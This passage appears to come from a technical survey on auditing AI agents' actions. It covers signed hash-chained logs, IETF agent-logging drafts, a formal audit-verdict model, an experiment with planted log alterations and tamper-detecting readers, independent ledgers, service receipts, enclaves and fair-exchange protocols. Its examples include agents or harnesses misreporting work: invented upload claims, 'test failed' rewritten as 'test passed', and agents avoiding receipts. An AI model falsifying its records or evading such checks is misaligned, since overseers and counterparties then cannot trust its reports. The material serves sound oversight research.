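A signature identifies the provider only as long as nobody else has its key. Sahu (2026) proposes another log format in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* and warns that someone who steals the key can write a well-formed log of events that never happened, or change an old entry and re-sign everything after it. Nothing in the format would reveal either forgery.

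Farley treats every record signed with a stolen key as suspect, and recommends that operators replace their keys and publish the period in which each is valid. These steps alone don't stop backdating, because the thief can give a forged entry a date inside the valid period. A timestamp from an outside service can show that the thief didn't write an entry, if the service dated the entry's hash before the theft.

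*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect old log entries on a machine that an attacker later captures. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it using a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, and deletes the old key. An intruder who breaks in at 17:30 finds only the current key and cannot use it to forge the entry from 16:52. A trusted party that holds the first key can derive all the others and check the log.

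The provider, which owns the machine, could still keep a copy of the first key or write false entries from the start. In a message quoted in Travis H.'s mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey acknowledged that such logs work only if the machine "is honest when the logs are written".

A provider may also falsely claim that its key was stolen in order to disown an awkward entry. An early checkpoint would not disprove the claim, because the theft could have happened before the checkpoint. The two companies can address this in their agreement by making each responsible for whatever its key signs until it reports the key stolen.

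The client also needs to know whose key it is checking. A forger can put a new public key into a record and sign the record with the matching secret key, and the signature will verify. Farley calls this "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. The client should get the provider's public key separately when it places the order, for example from the provider's website.

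### Draft formats for agent logs

Sahu's and Farley's formats, both from August 2026, are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone revises or replaces them. Both drafts call a log entry a "receipt", but the operator's side signs it. In a dispute with another company, the entry is therefore still a local record, and it is weaker evidence than a receipt from the client's file server.

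In Sahu's format, each entry records what the agent attempted, whether it succeeded and when. A control program running beside the agent signs the entries. Anyone with the log and the right public key can check it offline, which suits closed networks and auditors who don't trust an online service. The format therefore can't require an outside checkpoint, and Sahu says that anyone who needs to detect missing final entries must add one. Each link is a hash of the exact bytes the signer sent for the previous entry, so two checking programs won't disagree about a link merely because they lay out the same data differently. Commercial software for macOS already uses the format.

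Farley's main type of entry records a decision about whether an agent may use a tool. An "allow" entry shows that the agent had permission, but not that the tool ran or worked, so a second entry, written afterwards, records those facts. A provider could hold signed "allow" entries for 40 uploads and still have delivered only 38 pages.

An entry in this format can also cite evidence from someone else, such as a statement by the company that hosts the client's inbox. Farley lets readers count that evidence as independent only if they can verify its signature with a key obtained elsewhere and know that the key belongs to somebody outside the control of whoever signed the entry. Otherwise a provider could invent a hosting company and sign on its behalf. Chaining is optional in Farley's draft. Gomes Marques (2026) has proposed a stricter version for compliance records that requires chaining and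 adds rules for anchoring the log externally. A proof of concept for Farley's format sends entries to Rekor, a public log whose dates the operator cannot choose.

Both drafts advise against putting sensitive content in the log. Sahu recommends hashes, counts and identifiers instead of messages and files. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries, and the chain remains valid because its links cover only hashes of the contents. This protects privacy, but the parties to a translation dispute then have to keep the pages themselves, because an evaluator can't judge the Spanish from a hash.

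A third draft comes from a larger group, including staff of Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to apply existing identity standards to agents. One of the IETF's working groups adopted their July text, and by September 2026 had replaced it with a draft named AIMS. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from inside the project, this stands for Agent Identity Management System. The July text requires durable audit records that are tamper-evident, without prescribing a method. They must cover at least seven matters:

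- the agent's identity
- the user or system it acted for, if there was one
- the tool or resource it used
- the action it requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time and a number identifying the transaction
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause

Zhao, who worked from the September draft, reports the same rule on tampering and also counts seven minimum fields. Zhao objects that these fields include the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. In the translation dispute, a record that met the minimum could show that the provider's agent used its upload tool on the client's inbox at 16:52 without showing which page it uploaded. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a record that meets the same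 minimum and also commits to the exact bytes of the request. If the request contained page 12, the record would be tied to that page.

### Testing a claim against the records

Zhao gives the most precise account of what records like these can settle. Zhao adds a decision rule to the policy, scope, records and writers that a claim has to name, and calls the claim "auditable" if its author has fixed all five before anyone reaches a verdict and the records can be obtained. The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish a violation, and "supported" if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

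In the example, the firm whose agent sends email through a gateway says that a person approves every external email. Zhao turns this into a narrower claim, that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The auditor can ask for the agent's own log, the server's log of grants, and the log of the gateway that every external email has to pass through. Zhao made up all the records for teaching, and no agent ran. Zhao then considers the case under five states of the evidence, A to E.

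In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. It contains no record of sent emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

In State B, the server logged a user's approval of email tx-19 at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs, so this email complied with the policy. Supporting the claim about March would still require the same match for every other delivery.

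In state C, the agent has sent email tx-23 to a press address. Its log records a user's confirmation in the chat window but no grant, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, doesn't record one either. Kasselman and colleagues specify that a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count as authorization unless it is bound to a grant. P-7 requires a grant, so this one email contradicts the claim about March. The missing grant doesn't show whether the user meant to send the email.

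For tx-31, in state D, the agent's log lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, which seems right because losing a log during a data migration doesn't show that the firm broke its email policy.

The fourth email (State E) is missing from the agent's signed log. It remains undecidable because its sender is unknown. The firm could also have rewritten the whole chain, since no outside party holds a checkpoint. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each email, which would show whether the agent sent this one.

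### Why support is harder than refutation

Zhao proves the limits under a simple model in which the audited party (the agent and the team running it) may leave out actions but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A decision rule is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

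The central lemma applies when two possible histories of March leave identical records but the claim is true in only one of them. The rule is applied to the same evidence in both cases, so it must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

Three corollaries follow from the lemma:

- **Coverage.** If the agent could always have sent one more forbidden email without changing the independent records, a sound rule can never return "supported".
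- **Authorization.** The same holds if the policy requires a person to approve each action with its details, and the independent records do not show that approval for some action. An approval that only the agent logged is not enough.
- **Integrity.** Signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints of the agent's own entries do not help with the coverage problem, because an email that the agent never logged changes none of them.

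In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a chain over the harness's own log similarly flagged none of 28 planted omissions and inventions.

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the records show one email that P-7 covers, and a complete log of grants has no grant for it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records, whatever happened with other emails. Supporting the claim requires a record that would have revealed any violation, because the claim covers all the emails, including any the auditor hasn't seen.

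Two of Zhao's assumptions need care in a dispute over payment. The first is that an agent won't invent log entries. An agent that hides forbidden emails has little reason to invent extra ones, but a provider that earns $5 a page has a reason to invent deliveries. The lemma still holds without this assumption, because its proof doesn't depend on it. A provider's log showing 40 uploads is consistent with either 40 or 38 pages having arrived, so the log alone cannot settle which happened. The second assumption, soundness, is very strict because it allows no mistakes. Someone who only has to decide which account is more likely could weigh the provider's past accuracy, or the condition of its other logs, and reach a decision where Zhao's rule would return "undecidable".

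Nobody has yet shown that auditors who use the method reach better verdicts. Zhao did not test this, but suggests doing so by planting known violations in complete sets of records, deleting some of the evidence, and counting how often people still reach the right answer.

### The case for signing anyway

Defenders of signed logs can accept all of this and still recommend them, because a signature commits the log's author to one account. That commitment is strongest if an early checkpoint fixes the log before its author knows what evidence other people hold.

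Suppose the provider's log falsely says "40 pages uploaded at 16:52", and the client receives a checkpoint at 16:55. A week later, the company hosting the client's inbox finds only 38 uploads. Because the client has the checkpoint, the provider can't rewrite its log to fit this finding without the client noticing, for example by moving the last two pages to 16:58 and a different server. It has to defend the original entry. If the agreement also requires a file hash and a confirmation code for each upload, the provider had to invent both for the two missing pages before it knew which pages anyone would check.

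The email case is another example. In state C, the agent's own entry establishes that it sent tx-23. In state E, there is no entry for the fourth email, and the sender remains unknown because people share the account. Since the log is signed, an outside checkpoint would stop the firm from quietly withdrawing the entry for tx-23 once it proved damaging.

An honest provider benefits too. If its log contained the figure 40 at 16:55, the client can't accuse it of making up the figure after the complaint arrived. Making the commitment need not slow the agent much, since *Agent Flight Recorder* aims to add less than a millisecond per event. But the commitment helps catch a lie only if someone else has evidence to compare with it. Without the hosting company's records, the client could prove that the provider had committed to 40 but would have only its own log to show that the figure was wrong.

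## Who besides the agent can keep a record?

Comparing an agent's log with someone else's record requires somebody to keep that record while the agent works. Having an expert closely read the agent's own log would be simpler, and Dai and colleagues tested how much such a reader can find.

### What a careful reader can find

Five coding harnesses attempted fourteen software-repair tasks, with at most seven minutes per run. Claude Sonnet 5 was the model in 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in another 140, and GPT-5.5 in 84 more that used only three of the harnesses. Three AI models and a group of volunteers then read logs from these runs. The models had to determine what the agent did, which fault it was dealing with and whether anyone had altered the log, and the volunteers repeated parts of this. Besides the logs, the models and volunteers saw the failing test's output from before the run and the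 final changes to the code.

To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers changed one entry in each of 115 logs by removing it, rewriting it or adding something that never happened. They made the changes so subtle that a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copy even with the original beside it, so readers may notice cruder tampering more easily. The table covers the runs that Claude Sonnet 5 drove.

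| Reader | Named the right fault | Called an altered log altered | Called an untouched log altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority vote) | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The logs helped the models a great deal in working out what had gone wrong. With only the final code, the models identified the fault in at most 17% of runs. Detecting alterations to the logs was much harder. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered logs from untouched ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught more, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched logs as altered. If one log in ten were altered, about 52% of the logs flagged by Claude Sonnet 5 would actually be altered, compared with only 18% of those flagged by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

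Two of the models also read the 28 false logs that the harness's own hash chain had failed to flag. The harness had left out a model reply in 14 of them and added a made-up sentence to the other 14. When asked whether each log was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 logs with a made-up sentence, but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. It also rejected 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected honest logs at least as often as false ones. When asked only what had happened, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the made-up sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

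The models also had to quote the passages behind their answers and say whether each answer rested on anything besides the agent's own words. All three overstated the share of answers that did, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Someone reading the translation provider's log could similarly mistake "all 40 pages uploaded" for a system message when it is only the agent's summary.

Logs can lose entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps like this affected 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of the 365 unaltered logs the researchers checked, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

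Few operators can currently offer a better record. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and the other thirteen had none. The audit relied on a language model that had to cite the file and line behind each verdict. A second company's model also found no independently checkable record in any framework. People checked a sample of the audit's other verdicts, but not this finding.

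### A ledger outside the harness

A second writer is a party that keeps its own record of the same events and that the agent and its harness don't control. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so Dai and colleagues built a second writer that recorded both. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor logged every program that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to the resulting ledger.

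A short program then compared the ledger with the harness's log to find omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and inventions or changes, which appear only in the log. If the translation provider used this method, the program would find an omission if the model wrote "pages 12 and 31 failed" and the log lacked that sentence. It would also find an invention if the log contained "all 40 pages uploaded" but the model never wrote it.

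The program caught all 28 of the logs that the harness had falsified. The test on the GPT-5.5 runs was the most convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before those logs existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. It also correctly reported that some of the untouched logs were missing tool calls, which SWE-agent had dropped.

In another test, on DeepSeek V4 Pro logs in five formats, the program found 109 of 115 alterations. The false-alarm rate in this test is harder to interpret because it depends on a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. With the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, the program wrongly flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs. After they extended the list, it flagged one, but they had already seen these logs. An attacker who knew the rules could also get some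 invented text past the original check, although a small repair fixed this.

The ledger needs both the proxy's record and the monitor's. In 14 runs, the researchers made a harness change "test failed" to "test passed" before either the model or the log received the result. The proxy's record then contained the same false result as the log. But the monitor had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Similarly, a failed upload of page 12 could leave an exit code even if the harness reported to the model that the upload had worked.

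In a dispute between companies, the ledger's main weakness is that the operator runs it. Dai and colleagues assume the operator is honest, but the client in the translation dispute has no reason to assume this. The researchers therefore looked for a copy that the operator could not change, and found one at the model provider, the company that serves the model. The provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs matched the ledger byte for byte. However, these copies cover only the model's side, and they don't exist if the operator runs a model on its own machines.

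The ledger also has gaps. A run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the ledger records only its exit code. The comparison also can't check the prompts that a harness writes. The evidence comes from short coding tasks under a single operator, and logs from longer jobs may be harder to match.

Some designs put the second writer in a gateway that the agent's calls pass through, as in Zhao's email example. *PCM* (2026) labels each tool result to show whether the agent reported it or a separate gateway ran the call and reported it. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a separate program holds the agent's credentials, signs every call that needs them and logs it. It also sends the latest hash of its log with each call, so every service the agent uses holds a checkpoint. An administrator can stop the program, but this leaves a provable gap in the log. File edits need no credentials,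 so the log can only record what the agent's own software reports about them. A gateway like this protects an operator against its own agent, but it protects the client much less because the provider's operator usually runs the gateway too.

### Receipts from the service an agent calls

The service at the other end of a call also sees it, and can sign a receipt. *Notarized Agents* turns this idea into a protocol called Sello. Suppose the provider's agent uploads page 12 to the company that hosts the client's inbox. Under Sello, the upload would go as follows:

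1. The agent presents an authorization token, a signed pass that shows it may use the inbox. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, here the translation company. The signature stops the agent from substituting a different key.
2. The hosting company stores the page and writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of what it received and sent back, the result and the time.
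3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs the encrypted version with its own key, and publishes it to a transparency log, a public log whose operator others can catch if it alters entries.
4. The owner later searches the log for receipts that carry the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Encryption allows the receipts to be stored in a public log without revealing the business activity they record. Sello also determines which receipts are still valid using the log's timestamps, which someone with a stolen key can't choose. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the time to send it to a public log.

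Most other receipt systems, like Sahu's and Farley's, leave the signing to the operator's side, so they do little for the client. In Agent Receipts, the platform that runs the agent signs, and in Pipelock, a separate program that the operator deploys beside the agent does. AgentROA signs at a gateway on the edge of the operator's network, but submits the results to a public log. *CATP* (2026) signs a receipt for each decision about what an agent may do and ties it to the log up to that point. The receipt does not cover later entries or any log that the operator withholds.

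In other designs, both sides contribute to the record. Signet lets a server sign its response to an agent with the server's own key. In the *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), each institution keeps a ledger, and the receiving institution's acknowledgement goes into both. If the two ledgers agree, there is little to dispute about what was sent. If the receiving institution never acknowledges the request, the sender has only its own entry.

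*Notarized Agents* acknowledges gaps in Sello, the first being that an agent can avoid leaving receipts by not calling services that issue them. This matters a lot to an owner who wants to know everything its agent did, but less in the translation dispute, where the provider wants to prove delivery and so has good reason to use an inbox that issues receipts.

Retrieval can also be incomplete. A log operator could return only 38 of 40 receipts, and all 38 would pass every check. The reference version of Sello uses the Rekor log, which may not support searches by the token's hash without extra software. The owner can download the whole log and search it, or have services publish to several logs.

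A service may also collude with one of the parties and sign a false receipt. If an action involves several independent services, they would all have to lie. But only one company sees page 12 arrive in the inbox, and it is the client's supplier, so the provider might worry about its neutrality.

The largest problem is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and according to the paper, none did in May 2026. The paper suggests that regulators could require receipts, that customers might pay more for services that issue them, or that payment systems could require a receipt before settling a payment. Requiring receipts for payment would suit the translation job best, because the two companies could agree to use an inbox that issues receipts and to pay only for pages that have one.

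Finally, only the provider's side can decrypt these receipts, so it could show the client the favourable ones and withhold one that records an "error" for page 31. The paper proposes encrypting receipts so that a regulator can read them too. The same method could give the client or an evaluator access, but nobody has built this yet.

### Witnesses who replay the run

A receipt covers one call, while the system in *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) also checks whether each computer in a network followed its program.

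When a computer sends a message, it logs it and attaches a signed hash of its log. The recipient logs the message and that hash, then replies with a signed hash of its own log. Each side then has proof that the other logged the message, and neither can fabricate a message from the other.

Each computer also has witnesses, which are other computers that collect its signed hashes and check that it keeps only one log. From time to time they fetch the log, feed the recorded inputs into their own copy of the computer's software, and compare the outputs with those in the log. The software must be deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same outputs), so any difference proves a fault. Suppose a computer with 10 units of storage promises 5 to one customer and 8 to another. Each promise looks fine to the customer, but a witness with the whole log can detect that the two add up to 13.

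Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish a computer that is "exposed", because someone holds proof of its fault, from one that is "suspected", because it hasn't answered. A suspected computer can clear itself by answering. Their guarantee has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct one, the correct computers eventually expose it or an accomplice, or suspect one of them permanently. They also permanently suspect any computer that never acknowledges a correct computer's message.
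- **Accuracy.** No correct computer is ever exposed or permanently suspected by another correct one.

Completeness requires each computer, or at least one of its witnesses, to be correct. In a network of 1,000 computers of which up to a tenth may be faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses. If the network's designers accept a 1-in-1,000 risk that some computer has only faulty witnesses, the paper's formula reduces this number to six.

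This would help with page 12. If the client never acknowledged it, the provider could send the page to the client's witnesses, who would pass it on. The client would then have to acknowledge the page or remain under suspicion. But an acknowledgement on Friday does not show that the page first arrived before Tuesday's deadline. PeerReview also can't check facts from outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. PeerReview would also fail to detect a provider that reports bad Spanish as good Spanish.

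### Why a language model's run is hard to replay

Language models rarely meet PeerReview's requirement of determinism. Computers round numbers during calculations, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In common floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The model's server may change the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. These tiny differences can make the model choose a different word, which changes the rest of the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent the same input to a Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always had to choose the most likely next word. So if a witness reran the translation of page 12 and got different Spanish, that alone would not show a fault.

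One solution is for a witness to replay everything except the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) records the model's output and treats it as an input, and *NovaFabric* (2026) can also rerun an agent with the recorded replies. If the recorded reply was "upload page 12", the witness can check whether the harness would have made that call. The witness still has to trust the recorded reply, unless the model provider's copy confirms it.

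In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) work out which agent caused an accident by replaying the run without one agent's command and checking whether the accident still happens. The replay can be exact, but only if the model's weights are fixed and the server handles one run at a time and does nothing else. With an ordinary hosted model, they repeat the replay many times and report a statistical result. They also can't detect an instruction that reached an agent outside the recorded channel.

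Karvonen and colleagues check which model a company ran by comparing individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole texts. The company and the checker share the random seed that determines how the model picks among likely tokens. For each token in the finished text, the checker tests whether its own copy of the model would have chosen the same one. More than 98% of tokens match when both sides run the same model. If the company secretly used a heavily compressed version to save money, the method could almost always detect this from 300 tokens. The checker needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

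Cryptographic proofs could remove that requirement, but they have been very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that needed about 44 minutes per token for a small model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone with an ordinary computer check that a hosted response came from the promised model, within a tolerance for rounding, without revealing the model's weights. These checks can't show that the pages arrived, so they matter in the translation dispute only if the agreement named a particular model.

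### Secure hardware and notarised web sessions

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area designed to keep out even the machine's owner. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how the hardware hashes the program when it loads, then signs a statement containing that hash and a hash of the program's input and output. The signing key traces back to a company such as Intel or Amazon. If the two sides had agreed on an upload program, the provider could run it in an enclave and show that this exact program sent page 12 and received the reply "stored".

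The client needs to know what the program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an attestation of secret code shows only that some particular code ran, not that the code is trustworthy. The client must also trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have extracted secret keys from enclaves.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines a hardware statement with the agent's own log entry. The log records what the agent did and who authorised it, and the hardware statement shows the state of the machine at the time. In a small test, the checker detected a change to the fingerprint standing in for the model, and rejected both an old statement presented as new and a forged result attached to a genuine statement. Sokolov used a software imitation of a security chip and an artificial log, so the test shows that the procedure works but not how secure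 it would be on real hardware.

A provider can also get evidence from a website that issues no receipts. An ordinary copy of its session with the inbox proves little to anyone else, because both ends of an encrypted web connection share the same keys and the provider could correctly encrypt a fake "stored" reply. TLSNotary, an open-source project, prevents this by having the provider and a notary jointly run the provider's end of the connection, which neither can complete alone. Only the provider can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them. The provider can later reveal the parts it chooses, such as the confirmation for page 12, while keeping its password hidden.

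Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, measured how much notarisation slows an agent's calls to a hosted model. The first notarised message in a conversation usually took 15% to 80% longer than a direct call, and the 32nd took roughly two to seven times as long, because every message repeated the conversation so far. Sending calls through an enclave instead added about 1% to 20% to the time, but the enclave handles the unencrypted text. The public notary in their tests accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, which is too little for a long page. The provider could instead upload the page normally and notarise a short request for its status.

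TLSNotary (2026) explains that the notary could have helped to fabricate the session, so the proof fully convinces only the party that acted as notary. The translation client could be the notary, or the two sides could agree on one beforehand. TLSNotary also suggests requiring signatures from several notaries to rule out collusion.

A genuine transcript can still mislead. IPTF, a privacy task force in the Ethereum community, notes that if the website returned false data, the notarised copy will be valid but wrong. Grigor and colleagues warn that a party can present old proofs or only the favourable ones. The technology is also maturing. A roadmap from PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, scheduled the first production-ready version for the second half of 2026 and listed support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of the web's encryption protocol, as paused.

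### Second writers for the translation job

The table assumes that an outside company hosts the client's inbox and that the provider uses a hosted model.

| Possible writer | What it sees | Its incentives | Its blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty (the client) | Files that reach its inbox, and when it opens them | Saves money if it denies a delivery | Pages that failed or got lost on the way |
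| Called service (the inbox host) | Each upload, its contents and its time of arrival | Small stake in the $200, but the client is its customer | Pages sent elsewhere, and attempts that never reached it |
| Gateway on the provider's side | Calls that leave the provider's agent, and the replies | Usually works for the provider's operator | Calls that bypass it, and anything after the reply |
| Model provider | Text that goes to and from the model, probably including the translations | Little stake in the deal, but a duty to protect customers' data | The uploads, except as the harness describes them to the model |
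| Secure hardware | Which program ran, with its input and output | The maker wants buyers to trust its chips | Anything outside the program, including work on another machine |

The hosting company is the best place to start, because it receives the pages and probably wouldn't risk its reputation over one $200 order. If its records show 40 different pages by 16:53, the provider delivered on time under the default rule, whatever the client agent counted at 17:06. If they show 38, the provider needs a good explanation for the other two.

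The other record keepers can help explain a shortfall. The model provider's copies might show that the model never translated page 12, which would make the provider's claim of 40 pages very hard to believe. If the translation exists, a gateway log could show whether the agent tried to upload it and what reply it got. A failed attempt would explain the missing page but would not count as delivery.

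Two records can agree because they share a source, as with the reports of Ash's deleted email. If the client agent got its figure of 38 from a list on the hosting company's server, a mistake in that list would appear in both records. The provider could test this by asking the host for its raw upload log, or by producing a notarised session in which the server confirmed page 12.

For a $200 order, it is probably only worth asking the hosting company for records it already keeps. Enclaves and notaries make more sense for larger deals, or where the host refuses to help. If the client runs the inbox on its own server, only the client sees page 12 arrive, and it saves money by denying that it did. The provider then needs the client's signature before the client has a reason to withhold it.

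## Can two agents settle the matter by exchanging signed receipts?

Even when no outside company sees the pages arrive, the two agents can give each other evidence by signing a message at each stage of the job. This takes very little effort and needs no third party, but it works only while both agents keep signing.

### Five signed messages

The translation job needs five messages, linked in a hash chain.

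1. **Order.** The client signs the terms: 40 pages, $200, due at 17:00.
2. **Acceptance of the order.** The provider signs the order's hash.
3. **Delivery.** The provider sends the pages with a signed list of their 40 hashes.
4. **Acknowledgement of delivery.** The client signs the hash of that list and states when the files arrived.
5. **Acceptance of the work.** The client signs a statement that the pages meet the order.

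A party's signature does little to support its own case, so what it can prove to an outsider depends on the records it holds that the other party has signed.

| Who goes silent | What the client can prove | What the provider can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, after receiving the order | Nothing about the provider | The client offered $200 for 40 pages |
| Provider, after accepting the order | The provider agreed to the terms | The client offered $200 for 40 pages |
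| Client, after receiving the pages | The provider agreed to the terms and sent these 40 files | The client offered $200 for 40 pages |
| Client, after acknowledging delivery | The same | The client received these 40 files |
| Nobody | The same | The client received and approved these 40 files |

The worst case for the provider is a client that stops responding after receiving the pages. By then the provider has done all the work, but it can prove no more than it could before starting.

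A client can be hurt if the provider doesn't reply to its order. *Fair Exchange*, a survey by Torabi Dashti and Mauw, describes a seller who signs a letter saying that the buyer will own a property, and owe the price, as soon as the buyer signs too. The buyer can sign at any time, and until then the seller can't sell to anyone else and doesn't know when ownership will pass. An order with no expiry time leaves the client in the same position, so the order should lapse unless the provider's acceptance arrives by, say, 14:15. The provider then needs to know whether its acceptance arrived in time.

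### Why more acknowledgements do not bring certainty

Before starting the translation, the provider could ask the client to confirm that it had received the acceptance. The client would then not know whether its confirmation had arrived, so it could not tell whether the provider was working on its pages. If the provider sent a further confirmation, the provider would not know whether that message had arrived.

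This is the Two Generals problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no exchange of messages lets them attack:

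1. Suppose that some number of delivered messages is enough, and take the smallest such number.
2. It can't be zero, because the second general would never have heard of the plan.
3. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. The generals always attack together, so the other general must attack even if the last message goes missing.
5. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a smaller number would have been enough. This contradicts step 1.

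The generals fail even on a night when every messenger gets through, because they have to allow for the possibility that one didn't.

Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of what each side knows about the other's knowledge. When the translations arrive, the client knows that they have arrived. When the client's acknowledgement arrives, the provider knows that the client knows. The client doesn't know that the provider knows this until another message arrives, and each message adds at most one such level. A fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The generals would need common knowledge of the attack, and Halpern and Moses prove that messages can't create common knowledge if nothing guarantees their delivery. Weaker forms of common knowledge, in which both sides come to know something eventually or within a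 fixed time, are possible on more dependable networks.

### The withheld receipt

To settle a $200 dispute, the provider usually needs only the client's signed acknowledgement, which a judge can check without having watched the exchange of messages. The provider doesn't have to act at the same moment as the client, or know what the client knows about the provider's knowledge. If the acknowledgement gets lost, the provider can resend the delivery and the client can sign again.

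Cryptographers call this non-repudiation, because it stops someone from denying what they did. Non-repudiation of origin shows that a party sent a particular message, and non-repudiation of receipt shows that a party received it. Zhou and Gollmann (1997) write in *Evidence and non-repudiation* that its ultimate purpose is to resolve disputes using evidence the participants hold. In the translation job, the signed delivery gives the client evidence of origin, and the acknowledgement gives the provider evidence of receipt.

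The client has little reason to send the acknowledgement. By then it has the pages, and its signature would only help the provider claim $200. If the client instead signs before receiving the pages, the provider can keep the receipt and send nothing.

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, deal with this by splitting the message into a locked file and its key, with a small role for a trusted third party. Kim, Park and Baek set out the steps in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*. In the translation job, they would be:

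1. The provider encrypts the 40 pages and sends the locked file with a signature.
2. The client signs a receipt for the locked file, which it can't yet read.
3. The provider gives the key to the third party, which publishes it with a signed confirmation.
4. Both sides collect the key and the confirmation.

To prove that the client received the pages, the provider shows a judge the pages, the locked file, the key, the client's receipt and the third party's confirmation. The judge checks both signatures and confirms that the key unlocks the file to give those pages. To prove that the pages came from the provider, the client shows the same evidence, but with the provider's signature in place of its own receipt. The provider's evidence shows only that the client had the locked file and could have collected the key.

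The client has to sign before it can read the file, so its receipt doesn't show whether the Spanish is any good, and acceptance must remain a separate message. If the file turns out to contain rubbish, the client can prove that the provider sent it.

Without a deadline, the provider could collect the receipt, wait until the client had deleted the apparently useless locked file, and then publish the key. It would then have complete evidence of a delivery that the client could no longer read. One version of the protocol therefore sets a time after which the key is no longer public. Kim and colleagues found that the provider could still publish the key moments before that time and disrupt the client's connection until the key was gone. They let the client use its receipt to set an earlier deadline for publishing the key. For example, if the provider has to publish by 17:00 and the key stays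 up until midnight, the client has seven hours to collect it. The scheme depends on all three parties having a reliable common time.

Kim and colleagues also point out that anyone who obtains the locked file can open it with the published key. Their other change lets the third party publish information from which only the client can compute the key. A client with unpublished product descriptions would want that version.

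### Why two parties cannot solve this alone

Zhou and Gollmann's third party does very little, so it is natural to ask whether a cleverer exchange could do without it. In 1980, Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed that none could. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in another survey called *Fair Exchange*, reproduce the argument. Applied to the pages and their receipt, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that two parties who distrust each other have a protocol that is always fair, so that either both get what they want or neither does. It must end after a finite number of messages.
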